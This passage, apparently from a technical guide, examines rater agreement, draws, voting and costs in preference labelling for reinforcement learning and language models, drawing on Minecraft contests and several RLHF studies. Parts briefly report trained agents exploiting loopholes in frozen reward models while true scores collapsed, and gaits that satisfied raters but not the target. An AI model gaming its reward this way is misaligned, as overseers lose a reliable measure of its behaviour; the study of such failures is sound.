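Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa is a similar measure for larger groups of raters. Krippendorff's alpha also works with missing answers and can treat "left" against "draw" as a smaller disagreement than "left" against "right".

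The table shows how a rater's accuracy affects agreement when left and right are equally common. The last column gives the accuracy of a majority vote among three equally accurate raters.

| Each rater is right | Two raters agree | Kappa | Majority of three is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 0.04 | 65% |
| 70% | 58% | 0.16 | 78% |
| 80% | 68% | 0.36 | 90% |
| 90% | 82% | 0.64 | 97% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 0.81 | 99% |

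The bottom row uses Christiano and colleagues' assumption that raters answer at random 10% of the time. Half of those answers are right by luck, so a rater is right at most 95% of the time, and two raters agree on at most about 90% of pairs. That limit applies when one clip is far better than the other, and the model predicts less agreement on closer pairs. In the example from the first section, where a rater has a 71% chance of picking the better clip, two raters would agree only 59% of the time.

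Estimating raters' accuracy from their agreement is risky because pairs differ in difficulty. Suppose half of the pairs are so easy that everyone gets them right, and raters guess at random on the other half. Each rater is right 75% of the time, and two raters agree on 75% of pairs, but the formula would give an accuracy of 85%.

The formula also assumes that raters make their mistakes independently, which isn't true of a shared illusion like the one with the robot hand.

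#### How draws change the figures

If raters can also answer "draw", the agreement expected by chance depends on how often they do so. The next table shows this for two hypothetical raters who use "draw" equally often and split their other answers evenly between left and right. It includes a draw rate of zero and three rates from the Minecraft contests.

| Draw rate | Agreement by chance | Kappa if raw agreement is 70% |
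|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0.40 |
| 28% | 34% | 0.55 |
| 44% | 35% | 0.54 |
| 80% | 66% | 0.12 |

Raw agreement of 70% is respectable when raters call 28% of pairs draws, but it is barely better than chance when they call 80% draws, because two people guessing at that rate without watching the videos would agree on 66% of pairs.

Allowing draws can also raise or lower raw agreement, depending on whether raters share a rule for when to use them. Suppose 60 of 100 pairs of clips have a clear winner, which each rater identifies 95% of the time, and the other 40 are too close to call.

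- **No draw option:** Raters guess on the close pairs and agree on 74% of all pairs.
- **A shared rule:** Both raters answer "draw" on every close pair, and agreement rises to 94%.
- **No shared rule:** Each rater answers "draw" on a random half of the close pairs and guesses on the rest, and agreement falls to 69%.

In the last case, leaving out every pair on which either rater called a draw would raise agreement from 69% to 85%. Anyone who publishes an agreement figure should therefore report the draw rate and which pairs the figure covers. The instructions should also explain when to call a draw. The 2022 waterfall form did this for some questions, telling raters to choose "draw" if neither player had built a waterfall.

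### What a majority of three buys

If each rater is right 80% of the time, a majority vote among three gets about 90% of pairs right, which roughly halves the errors at three times the cost.

For most purposes, taking a majority vote of three answers per pair is a poor use of the budget. Suppose a project can afford 900 answers from such raters, enough for one answer on each of 900 pairs or three on each of 300. As in the calculation for rater fatigue, the number of pairs needed to detect an agent's advantage grows with the inverse square of the advantage that remains after rater errors. Voting therefore reduces the number of pairs needed by a factor of 1.7 here, and by no more than 2.25 for raters of any accuracy. Since voting triples the cost of each pair, 900 different pairs are better for a ranking. The same is probably true for training, where new pairs also show the reward model more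 of the game.

Voting is worth the extra answers when each verdict matters, as in a small test set used to check a reward model, or when there are few videos to judge. A collector can also ask two raters first and call in a third only if they disagree. With two possible answers, this gives the same result as always asking three. If each rater is right 80% of the time, it takes an average of 2.32 answers per pair, 23% fewer than always asking three. If draws are allowed, three raters can give three different answers, so the collector needs a rule for that case, such as counting it as a draw.

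Combining raters' votes removes only the mistakes they make independently. If the camera angle misleads every rater on 10% of pairs, adding raters cannot raise accuracy above 90%.

### Draw rates in the two Minecraft contests

Milani and colleagues report that raters called a draw in 80% of comparisons in 2021. They cite the 2021 retrospective by Shah and colleagues for this figure, but that paper contains no draw rate, and there is no split by task. The 2022 figures are more detailed:

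| Task, 2022 | Judgements | Draws | Draw rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 722 | 201 | 28% |
| MakeWaterfall | 682 | 210 | 31% |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 914 | 404 | 44% |
| BuildVillageHouse | 731 | 320 | 44% |
| All tasks | 3,049 | 1,135 | 37% |

The share of judgements that produced a clear preference rose from 20% in 2021 to 63% in 2022, so the same number of judgements gave about three times as many clear preferences for separating the agents.

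Careful raters could have produced the 80% draw rate in 2021. If agents complete a task 11% of the time and a rater calls a draw whenever both fail or both succeed, 80% of the answers will be draws. The 2021 agents were weak enough for this to be plausible. Shah and colleagues say that teams made little progress on building a house and that all received roughly similar scores for it.

Better agents are therefore one explanation for the drop. Teams in 2022 could start from a large model that had already learned to play Minecraft from video, and Milani and colleagues say that the resulting agents could all find their way around. The agents differed in whether they could place blocks and act coherently. Draws in 2022 were also more common in the two building tasks, which are harder, and this fits the same explanation.

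The raters also changed, and Milani and colleagues warn that this may account for the difference. Crowd workers whose answers can be rejected may avoid "draw" because it looks lazy. The direct questions on the 2022 form may also have had an effect, because a rater who has just noted that only one player found a cave has a reason to pick that player.

The pool of players also changed. The 2021 leaderboard listed ten teams and a simple baseline. The 2022 pool of 17 added the two human experts and the random agent, who are easy to tell apart from the rest. At least one of these three appears in 45 of the 136 possible pairings. If the software had chosen all pairings equally often and raters had never called a draw in those 45, the draw rate among the other agents would have been 56%. The software does seem to have chosen fairly evenly, since pairings among six players whom Milani and colleagues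 analysed separately make up 13% of the judgements, against an expected 11%. The experts and the random agent can therefore explain only part of the drop.

The method of choosing pairs probably increased the number of draws rather than lowering it, because picking pairs to reduce uncertainty in the ranking tends to favour evenly matched agents.

The published figures can't separate the effects of better agents, different raters and a different form. A new project could get more information from draws by splitting the draw option into "both did well" and "both failed", which takes raters no extra time.

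### Why a TrueSkill uncertainty does not measure agreement

The only measure of uncertainty in the contest rankings is the TrueSkill standard deviation. It depends mostly on how many comparisons the agent has been through, so a small value is weak evidence that the raters agreed.

If every rater picked left or right by coin toss, all agents would have nearly equal scores with small standard deviations after thousands of comparisons, even though the raters agreed no more often than chance. But when five raters unanimously prefer one agent to another, the standard deviations remain large because there are only five results.

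Measuring agreement requires two people to judge the same pair of videos. Neither Shah and colleagues nor Milani and colleagues report how often two such raters gave the same answer, in 2021 or 2022. In the 2022 results, the human experts came first and the random agent last on every task. That rules out widespread random answering, but it doesn't show how reliable the answers were for close pairs, which the prizes depended on.

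Anyone can probably calculate the missing agreement figure from the public 2022 dataset, which lists the videos behind each judgement. With 17 players in ten worlds, each task has 1,360 possible pairs of videos, assuming one video per player and world. If the software chose evenly among these pairs, the dataset should contain about 860 cases where two judgements concern the same pair. That would be enough to estimate agreement to within a few percentage points, as long as the two judgements came from different workers.

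### Agreement over the course of training: Metcalf and colleagues

The Minecraft contests compared finished agents, whereas *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) measured how agreement changes while an agent learns. The researchers trained a simulated two-legged figure to stand, walk and run, and had 50 people judge each pair of clips. In all, 2,033 people from 46 countries gave about 280,000 answers.

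Each agent trained for 500,000 steps and received ten rounds of feedback during the first 190,000. In each round, the crowd judged 200 pairs of clips, choosing one clip, "equal" or "cannot tell" for each pair. The most common answer became the label, and the reward model learned from 100 of these labelled pairs. For comparison, other agents learned from synthetic labels.

#### How often people agreed

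Fleiss' kappa, calculated across all three tasks, rose from about 0.1 (poor agreement) in the first round to 0.45 (moderate agreement) in the last. These values would correspond to raters being right about 66% and 84% of the time if there had been only two possible answers and all pairs had been equally hard.

In the first round, the agent had not yet learned anything about its three tasks, so the same clips served for all of them. People had to decide which of two nearly random movements looked more like walking, and on most pairs the crowd had only a weak preference. Later clips more often contained one movement that was clearly better. Measured agreement therefore depends on how skilled the agents are, and agreement early in training is weak evidence of the raters' abilities later on.

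Metcalf and colleagues also compared the crowd's labels with the synthetic ones. In the first round, the two sets matched on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. The synthetic rater never called a draw, so every human "equal" counted as a mismatch, which explains part of the disagreement.

#### How well the agents learned

The next table scores each agent's performance on a scale where an agent trained directly on the true reward scores 1. The top row comes from a separate test in which agents trained briefly after one round of labels on identical clips. Each value is the average of ten runs.

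| Crowd labels / synthetic labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one round of labels | 0.66 / 0.54 | 0.87 / 0.69 | 1.01 / 0.96 |
| During the ten rounds | 0.59 / 0.60 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.40 / 0.42 |
| After the last round | 0.61 / 0.96 | 0.80 / 0.91 | 0.53 / 0.60 |

Crowd labels were better than synthetic labels at the very start, about equal during the feedback rounds, and worse afterwards. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that the crowd did well early on because raters could call two meaningless movements a tie, while the program that produced the synthetic labels always had to pick one. They argue that the crowd did worse later because judging gets harder as the agent approaches the target behaviour.

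The paper's agreement data make that explanation doubtful. People agreed with each other more in the late rounds, and the paper notes that this suggests the judgements were getting easier. In the last two rounds, people's judgements matched the synthetic labels less often for walking, but slightly more often for standing and running.

Careless answers can't explain the gap either. If each person is right only 66% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of 50 people is right about 99% of the time. The crowd's labels were therefore much more reliable than the single answers most projects use, but the agents still fell behind.

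More likely, people shared a standard that differed from the true reward, or they saw no difference between two good clips where the program measured a small one. The walking agent gives some support to the first explanation. After training on the crowd's labels, it ran instead of walking, with both feet off the ground at once. Raters may have rewarded brisk forward movement without checking whether a foot stayed on the ground.

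#### Keeping only the pairs people agree on

When many raters judge each pair, discarding the pairs they disagree on might improve results. Metcalf and colleagues tested this by training agents on the 100 first-round pairs with the highest agreement, the 100 with the lowest, or 100 chosen at random.

| Pairs used for training | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
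| Random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Lowest agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Low-agreement pairs gave the worst results on every task. High-agreement pairs beat randomly chosen pairs only for running, and that difference was within the normal variation between runs. For walking, high-agreement pairs did much worse than random ones. Pairs on which everyone agrees are probably the easy ones, so a reward model trained only on them learns little about close comparisons.

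The test covers only one round of labels, and the high and low groups shared 27 pairs because only 173 pairs were usable. Even so, the test gives no reason to pay for several answers per pair just to filter the labels.

### What labelling errors cost the trained agent

Low agreement between raters matters for training only if it makes the agent worse. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained agents on both human and synthetic labels, and comparing the results gives a rough idea of the size of this effect.

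On most Atari games, human labels did about as well as the same number of perfect synthetic labels, or slightly worse. Often, 5,500 human labels did about as well as 3,300 synthetic ones. On the robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on the four-legged Ant, where they did significantly better, apparently because the instructions told raters to prefer an upright robot.

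These ratios are uncertain because each human result comes from a single run, and a lucky or unlucky run could easily change a game's ratio.

Random slips would have to be fairly common to explain a 40% loss on their own. Under the inverse-square rule, if a share *e* of the labels are wrong, a label is worth (1 − 2*e*)² as much as a perfect one. The assumed 10% of random answers would make 5% of the labels wrong, which reduces their value by 19%. A 40% loss would require about 11% wrong answers. This is only a rough guide, because the rule describes how many comparisons it takes to tell two agents apart, and errors may affect a reward model differently.

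#### Slips and different goals

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) looked more closely at why human labels do worse. Their agents played nine Atari games, learning first from recordings of an expert player and then from up to 6,800 comparisons. The clips were the same length as in 2017, and the raters were again contractors instructed to judge only what they saw.

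Human labels gave better results than synthetic labels only in BeamRider. They gave similar results in most games and clearly worse results in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The results for human labels came from one run per game, compared with three for synthetic labels.

The worse results could arise because raters make mistakes or because they reliably prefer something other than a high score. To separate the two explanations, Ibarz and colleagues also trained agents on synthetic labels with deliberate errors. They report mistake rates of 5–10% for human labels and found that errors were a serious problem only in Montezuma's Revenge. If raters err independently at those rates, two of them would agree on 82–90% of pairs.

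Ibarz and colleagues attribute the poor results in Breakout and Pong to raters who tried to help by giving credit for behaviour that seemed to lead towards the goal, which researchers call *reward shaping*. This had worked well for Enduro in 2017, but Ibarz and colleagues found that their raters also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to explore in particular directions. This created "reward pits", where the agent repeated a fruitless movement because the reward model kept rewarding it.

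In Montezuma's Revenge, raters also penalised the agent for dying, which the game's score does not do. If success is measured by the score, this difference counts as a failure of the human labels, but someone who wants an agent that stays alive might prefer the raters' judgements.

In Qbert, the synthetic labels captured fine distinctions within a clip that human labels missed, such as whether the character had covered one tile or two. Over stretches of 1,000 steps, however, both reward models followed the true score well, and Qbert was not among the games where human labels did clearly worse. Clips of 1.7 seconds can therefore be enough for Qbert despite the 2017 failure, at least when the agent starts from an expert's recordings and doesn't have to learn the basics of the game from the labels.

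Together with the results of Metcalf and colleagues, this suggests that raters' occasional mistakes usually do less harm than a shared preference for the wrong thing. Collecting more labels dilutes the mistakes but doesn't remove a shared preference, however many raters there are. Watching what the trained agent does is a cheaper way to find such preferences than adding votes.

A project that collects all its labels before training has more reason to check them, because no later labels will correct the errors. Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents exploited loopholes in the reward models, and their scores collapsed while the predicted reward kept rising. When people kept labelling clips during training, performance sometimes dipped, especially with noisy labels, but raters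 could mark the new behaviour as bad and the agent recovered.

### Measuring agreement in a new project

To measure agreement, the collector gives a random sample of pairs to two raters each. If the raters agree on about 80% of them, 250 pairs are enough to estimate the agreement rate to within 5 percentage points. The second ratings take about 15 minutes in total for short clips and about 22 hours for full-episode videos. A small project using full-episode videos may therefore have to accept a margin of 10 points, which requires about 60 pairs and five and a half hours. The sample should not consist of pairs the software selected for being hard to predict.

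The repeated pairs recommended for measuring fatigue also show how often raters agree with themselves. Comparing this rate with how often they agree with each other, and with their results on the obvious check pairs, helps to identify the cause of low agreement.

| Pattern | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Raters repeat their own answers but contradict each other | They apply different standards | Add rules and examples to the instructions |
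| Raters contradict themselves about as often as each other | The pairs are very close or the videos are hard to follow | Lengthen the clips, or allow draws with a clear rule |
| Raters agree with each other but get obvious pairs wrong | They share a misunderstanding or a misleading view | Correct the instructions or move the camera |

If raters match their own earlier answers 95% of the time but match each other only 70% of the time, few of their disagreements are careless mistakes. Adding raters or giving them longer breaks won't help much, but telling them whether an unfinished house in the right style beats a finished one in the wrong style might.

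## How rating text responses compares

People often assume that judging video is slower and less reliable than judging text. Most published figures on preference judgements come from text, because developers train *language models*, the programs behind chatbots, in much the same way as the game agents of 2017. A person compares two written answers to the same request, or *prompt*, instead of two clips.

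### Speed and price

Short clips are much faster to judge than text. The 2017 contractors took about 3.6 seconds per pair, which isn't long enough to read two short paragraphs. Judging full-episode videos took about as long as demanding text tasks do.

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They report that this took "thousands of labeler hours". If that means between 2,000 and 10,000 hours, each comparison took roughly 2 to 9 minutes. Raters spent some of that time writing down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the post, which helped to expose ambiguous summaries.

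*WebGPT* (2021) gives the clearest published time for a text comparison. It describes a language model that answers questions by searching the web and citing what it finds. Raters took about 10 minutes on average to compare two of the model's answers, almost twice as long as comparing two Minecraft attempts. They read both answers and their references, marked how well the references supported each claim, and compared the answers on several points before giving an overall verdict. For most of the project, only the verdict was required in 90% of comparisons.

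| | Atari clips, 2017 | Minecraft attempts, 2022 | Reddit summaries, 2020 | Answers with references, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per comparison | 3.6 seconds | 323 seconds | about 2–9 minutes | about 10 minutes |
| Comparisons per hour | 1,000 | 11 | about 6–32 | about 6 |
| Wages per comparison at $15 an hour | 1.5 cents | $1.35 | $0.46–$2.31 | $2.50 |
| How often two raters agree | Not reported | Not reported | 72% | 73% |

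The last row is not a like-for-like comparison, because the two text studies treated ties differently.

Published prices for comparing ordinary chatbot answers are lower. *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* (2023) reports paying about 44 cents per comparison, or $35 for a set of 80. Three workers judged each pair, so each pair cost $1.32. At $15 an hour, 44 cents pays for 106 seconds of work. The actual Minecraft price of $4.87 was eleven times as high, but much of that difference came from the unexpectedly high hourly pay.

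No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to give a time per preference comparison for text. The closest is *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), in which crowd workers marked errors in single texts. They took 129 seconds per text, at a cost of about 50 cents. Checking both texts in a pair this carefully would take more than four minutes, plus the time to decide which is better.

In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models, Lambert says that very few open models come with human preference data and an account of how it was collected. He says a typical contract for human data costs about $500,000, and that much of the data in the first batches gets thrown out. A price per comparison calculated from the finished dataset would therefore understate the cost of each usable comparison, as it would for a video project that discards its pilot data.

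### Reading time and viewing time

Marc Brysbaert's 2019 review of 190 studies, *How many words do we read per minute?*, estimates that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. At that rate, a 30-word question and two 200-word answers take 108 seconds to read once. The next table compares this with viewing times, assuming the Minecraft attempts run to their time limits.

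| Material | One pass, side by side | One pass, one after the other |
|---|---|---|
| Two Atari clips | 1.7 seconds | 3.4 seconds |
| Two 200-word answers and the question | – | 108 seconds |
| Two 1,000-word answers and the question | – | 512 seconds |
| Two cave attempts of 3 minutes | 180 seconds | 360 seconds |
| Two house-building attempts of 12 minutes | 720 seconds | 1,440 seconds |

A person can read about 14 words in the 3.6 seconds that a clip comparison takes. Two text answers would have to be about 340 words each to take as long to read as two cave attempts take to watch side by side, and about 1,400 words each to match two house-building attempts.

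The source material can take longer to read than the answers. The Reddit summaries had at most 48 *tokens* (the word fragments that language models process), or about 36 English words, while the posts had up to 512 tokens, or about 385 words. Reading one of the longest posts and both its summaries takes nearly two minutes, of which the summaries take 18 seconds.

These times are for a single pass, and a reader has more control over the pace than a viewer. A reader can skim an introduction, go straight to the last line of a calculation, and reread a confusing sentence in a few seconds. Headings and paragraph breaks indicate roughly what a skipped passage contains. A viewer can also jump ahead, but a progress bar doesn't show where the player damaged a house. The one advantage of video is that a person can watch two clips at once, which isn't possible with two written answers.

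Judgements about text are also easier to check afterwards. Stiennon and colleagues found that their raters preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary, and suspected a mistake. They looked at 143 judgements and found 20 in which a rater strongly preferred the opening sentences. In 13 of those cases the summary had left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. The raters had been right, and because they had explained their choices, the researchers could check each explanation against a page of text. To check a claim about a 12-minute video, a researcher would first have to find the relevant moment.

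#### Ranking several answers at once

Raters can save reading time by ranking several answers to one prompt. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had raters rank four to nine answers at a time for InstructGPT, an early language model trained to follow instructions. Ranking *K* answers gives *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, which is 6 for four answers and 36 for nine.

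With a 30-word prompt and 200-word answers, reading nine answers takes 461 seconds, or about 13 seconds for each of the 36 possible pairs. That is an eighth of the time needed to read a single pair on its own, but it excludes the time spent ranking the answers.

The 36 comparisons carry less information than 36 independent ones, however, because some follow from others. If answer A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Nine answers can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so a ranking gives at most as much information as about 18.5 yes-or-no questions. Ouyang and colleagues found that when they shuffled the pairs and treated them as independent, the reward model *overfitted*, learning the particular examples too closely to predict new ones well. They fixed this by training on all the pairs from one prompt together.

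Ranking full-episode videos would be harder than ranking text responses, because a rater who has watched the fifth video has to remember the first or replay it, while a reader can glance back at an earlier answer. Several short clips could loop in a grid, but the 2017 experiments used only pairs.

### How often raters of text agree

Agreement figures for text mostly fall between 60% and 80%, but they mean different things, partly because of ties (the draws of the video studies). In a hypothetical set of 100 pairs, two raters choose the same answer on 50, choose opposite answers on 14 and both call a tie on 10. On the other 26, only one of them calls a tie. Their agreement depends on the scoring rule:

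- **Exact matches:** 60%, counting a tie as an answer like any other.
- **Half credit:** 73%, if a tie against a preference counts as half a match.
- **Ties left out:** 78%, counting only pairs on which both raters chose an answer.
- **No tie option:** about 68%, if raters guess whenever they would have called a tie.

The same opinions can therefore produce figures 18 points apart. Stiennon and colleagues left ties out when they compared raters with researchers. *WebGPT* gave ties half credit, as did *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a study of language models trained on public data.

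Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe the AI company Anthropic's early work on chatbots in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowd workers wrote their own requests, chose the better of two replies and continued the conversation from there. The rating scale had no midpoint, and the researchers discarded the weakest preferences, so their data contained no ties.

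Three later studies used other kinds of raters. *RMB* (2024), a test set for reward models, used university students. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for following instructions, recruited people with degrees and admitted only those who got at least nine out of ten obvious pairs right. Of the 50 people invited to take the test, 16 became raters. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three people compared 100 pairs of reasoning paths written by a language model. They chose from four possible answers, two of which were kinds of tie.

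| Material | Raters | Treatment of ties | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | Trained contractors, compared with researchers | Left out | 77% |
| Answers with references, 2021 | Mostly graduates, on hourly pay | Half credit | 73% |
| InstructGPT answers, 2022 | Screened contractors | Not stated with the figure | 73% |
| InstructGPT answers, 2022 | Contractors who took no screening test | Not stated with the figure | 77% |
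| Chatbot conversations, 2022 | Crowd workers, compared with researchers | No ties in the data | 63% |
| Answers to instructions, 2023 | Two annotators per pair | Half credit | 72% |
| Answers to instructions, 2024 | Screened crowd workers with degrees | Not stated with the figure | 60–74%, by type of task |
| Helpfulness of answers, 2024 | Students | Not stated with the figure | 70% |
| Harmlessness of answers, 2024 | Students | Not stated with the figure | 86% |
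| Reasoning paths, 2026 | Three annotators | Two kinds, each counted as an answer | 78% |

The last figure is calculated. All three raters gave the same answer on 70 of the 100 pairs, and all three differed on 5, so exactly two matched on the other 25. Comparing the raters two at a time gives 235 matches out of a possible 300.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports an even lower figure, with raters and researchers agreeing on the best of four summaries only 38% of the time. Two people guessing at random would agree 25% of the time with four options, compared with 50% with two.

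Agreement varies so much within text that an overall average means little. The students agreed 16 percentage points more often about harm than about helpfulness. Stiennon and colleagues found that agreement ranged from about 65%, for their least proficient raters on the hardest pairs, to about 85%, for their best raters on the easiest. The researchers agreed on only about 65% of the hardest pairs, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Discussion may have raised agreement by clearing up misunderstandings or by persuading people to go along with a colleague.

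The share of ties doesn't measure reliability either. Each of the three raters in the 2026 study called a tie on 41–53% of pairs, more than the 37% in the 2022 Minecraft contest, yet they agreed well.

Three results from rating text fit the evidence on clips. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority answer of three raters increased agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but they usually collected one answer per pair to cover more pairs. Removing answers that raters were less confident about made the reward model worse, and leaving out raters with low agreement didn't help.

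#### Agreement after filtering

High agreement in a published dataset may come from the way researchers cleaned it. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), a public dataset of rated answers, up to five people scored each answer, and the researchers kept the three scores that were closest together. They also removed raters who often disagreed with the others. Agreement was low at first, but the kappa for helpfulness was 0.71 after these checks. This kappa weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the scores, so a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point one.

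Keeping only the closest three of five answers can make raters appear to agree when they don't. On a left-or-right question, at least three of any five raters will give the same answer, so the filter would produce perfect agreement even if all five answered at random. The effect is weaker on a scale with more points, but an agreement rate calculated after filtering still overstates how often raters agree.

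*Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a weighted kappa of only 0.39 for preferences in the same dataset. It derives each rater's preference from the difference between their scores for the two answers. This may explain part of the drop, since a difference contains the errors in both scores. In a second dataset, mostly open-ended requests from real users, the weighted kappa was 0.27.

A newer dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), includes specialist material such as programming, for which raters had to meet stricter entry requirements. It again keeps the three closest of up to five judgements, and it drops the pair if those three are more than two points apart. The final label is the average of the three, rounded to a whole number. A pair can therefore be labelled a tie even if no rater judged it one, because on the scale from −3 to 3, scores of −1, 1 and 1 average 0.33, which rounds to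 0.

Such cleaning may be sensible for a training set, but a collector who wants to know how reliable the raters are should calculate agreement before cleaning the data, for both text and video.

#### Are judgements of video less reliable?

Published agreement figures don't show a clear difference in reliability between rating text and rating video clips. Reported kappas for text raters include 0.27 for open-ended requests and up to 0.77 in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*. In the walking-robot video study by Metcalf and colleagues, kappa rose from about 0.1 to 0.45 as the agent improved. These are different kinds of kappa and can't be ranked precisely, but the values overlap. The lowest video value comes from clips of nearly random movement, which have no real equivalent among fluent chatbot answers. The two best-known video projects published no agreement figures,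 so they can't show a difference either.

### Shared prompts and different starting situations

Two answers to the same prompt differ only in what the language model wrote, whereas two gameplay clips usually also start from different situations, which the rater has to allow for. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this makes human comparisons harder to interpret, although their agents still learned from them.

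The Bradley–Terry formula shows roughly how much this could matter. Suppose the play in one clip is better by one point, so that a rater comparing only the play picks it 73% of the time. Now suppose that one of the two clips, chosen at random, starts from a situation that looks two points better, and the rater doesn't allow for this. The rater then picks the better play 95% of the time when it has the better starting situation and 27% of the time when it doesn't. The average is 61%, so the rater's answers contain much less information about the play.

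Two raters will also disagree if one allows for the head start and the other doesn't, so the 2017 instructions were to ignore it.

Wilson and colleagues had earlier avoided the problem by assuming that the system could place the agent in any situation. Christiano and colleagues didn't make that assumption, because in a complex environment most situations picked at random could never arise in play. If the software can restore a saved game, a more practical solution is to have the agent play on twice from the same moment and show raters both continuations. This takes more playing time, and the same number of comparisons covers fewer situations.

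The 2021 Minecraft contest used the same world seed for both videos, so the players started in the same conditions, but those conditions diverge as they play. If one player walks north into a forest and the other south to a cliff full of caves, the second has an easier task from then on. A ranking can fairly reflect that advantage if the player chose the direction for a reason. If the choice was luck, only comparisons over many worlds will cancel out the advantage.

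Conversations don't diverge in this way. When Bai and colleagues collected conversations, the worker chose one of two replies at each step, and the next pair continued from the chosen one. Both replies in a pair therefore always followed the same conversation, however long it had become.

A shared prompt can still be unclear. The InstructGPT raters had to infer what a stranger wanted from a prompt, and Ouyang and colleagues warn that they could get this wrong. Workers who write their own prompts know what they want, but anyone checking their choices later has to guess. This may partly explain why Anthropic's researchers agreed with their workers only 63% of the time, though the researchers had also chosen those workers for how well they wrote, not how accurately they judged.

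### Errors that readers miss

Raters can read the claims in a written answer, but they have to infer from a gameplay clip what the player was trying to do. Text is therefore easier to understand, but a clear claim can still be false. When a clip shows a ship exploding, by contrast, the ship did explode, unless the camera angle is misleading, but the rater may misjudge whether the player aimed at it.

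Reading times don't include the work of finding false claims. Bai and colleagues told workers that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect them to check many facts. The workers often preferred answers containing web addresses that didn't work, though one click would have shown this. *WebGPT* asked raters to judge whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported each claim. It didn't ask them to establish whether answers were true, because its researchers thought that would be difficult and subjective. An answer that accurately repeats a mistaken source could therefore do well.

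Checking long technical answers could easily take longer than watching a full-episode video. If two answers make ten claims each and each claim takes a minute to check, comparing them takes 20 minutes plus reading time. Most raters will presumably check a few claims or none. They may agree because they trust the same confident wording, just as everyone who watched the robot hand from the same angle thought it had grasped the object.

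Length can also influence judgements of text. Stiennon and colleagues calculated that about a third of their larger model's gain from training on human feedback, compared with ordinary training, came from writing longer summaries. After a correction for length, their raters still preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones about 65% of the time. A longer summary can cover more of the post, so part of the preference for length is reasonable. Using clips of equal length avoids the problem, but full-episode videos can still differ in length because one player may finish in a minute and another use all the time allowed.

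### What a matched study would need

No study seems to have had the same people judge the same behaviour in both text and video. Every comparison between them therefore mixes the effect of the medium with differences in raters, pay, questions and difficulty.

Minecraft would allow a fairly clean comparison of video and text ratings on factual questions. Researchers could turn each recorded attempt into a 200-word account of what the player did, listing events without praise or blame. Some raters would compare the videos and others the accounts, with the same question and rule for ties. Researchers would have to leave out questions about appearance, such as which house looks better, because a written account can't show the house.

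Such a study would need about 290 pairs in each form, with two raters per pair, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 70% and 80% agreement. At the average time for cave attempts, the video judgements would take about 48 hours. Reading the accounts would take about 16 hours, so total wages at $15 an hour would be just under $1,000. The game's records could show which player found a cave, so the researchers could measure accuracy as well as agreement.

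## Reducing the number of human judgements needed

A project that can't afford enough judgements can choose more carefully which pairs of clips to compare, reuse existing human answers, or use software to generate some of the answers. Choosing pairs carefully adds almost nothing to the cost, so most projects would try it first.

### Choosing which pairs to show

A rater's answer adds little if the reward model could already predict it. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward predictors, each on a different random sample of the comparisons collected so far. To find less predictable pairs of clips, they picked those on which the predictors differed most in their estimates of the chance that a rater would choose the left clip.

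If three predictors put the chance that a person will prefer the first clip at 10%, 50% and 90%, the existing labels haven't settled which clip is better, so another human judgement would be useful. If all three put it at 50%, they agree that the clips are about equally good, and another judgement would change little. The average is 50% in both cases, and a single reward model would give that same estimate for both pairs, so its output couldn't be used to distinguish them.

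Christiano and colleagues compared the method with random selection, using synthetic labels, and found that it made the agent worse on some tasks. They call it a crude approximation and say that the system would ideally pick the pairs whose answers have the highest expected value for learning, which they left to future work.

The paper doesn't explain the poor results, but two causes are plausible. Predictors may disagree most about unusual situations that the agent will rarely meet again. They can also share a mistake, and because they then agree with each other, raters never see the pairs that would correct it. The test may even overstate how well the method works, because the synthetic rater never erred, while people probably make more mistakes on confusing pairs. A cautious collector would pick perhaps half of the pairs at random, which also provides a fair sample for measuring agreement.

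Selection for a ranking has a different aim. The rule in the 2022 Minecraft contest was to pick the pair that should reduce the uncertainty in the TrueSkill scores most. The effect of one result varies enormously, as these calculations with TrueSkill's standard settings show (they ignore draws and assume that the higher-rated agent wins if the ratings differ):

| Agents compared | Standard deviation before | Standard deviation after |
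|---|---|---|
| Two newcomers | 8.3 | 7.2 |
| Two established agents with equal scores | 1 | 0.99 |
| Two established agents 20 points apart | 1 | 0.9999 |

The rule therefore favours agents with few results and opponents of similar strength. Another comparison between an expert and the random agent would take five minutes and add little information. Milani and colleagues did not compare their rule with random pairing, so nobody knows how many judgements it saved. It is still a sensible default for ranking many agents, but it does not help with only two because there is no choice of opponent.

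### Reusing old judgements

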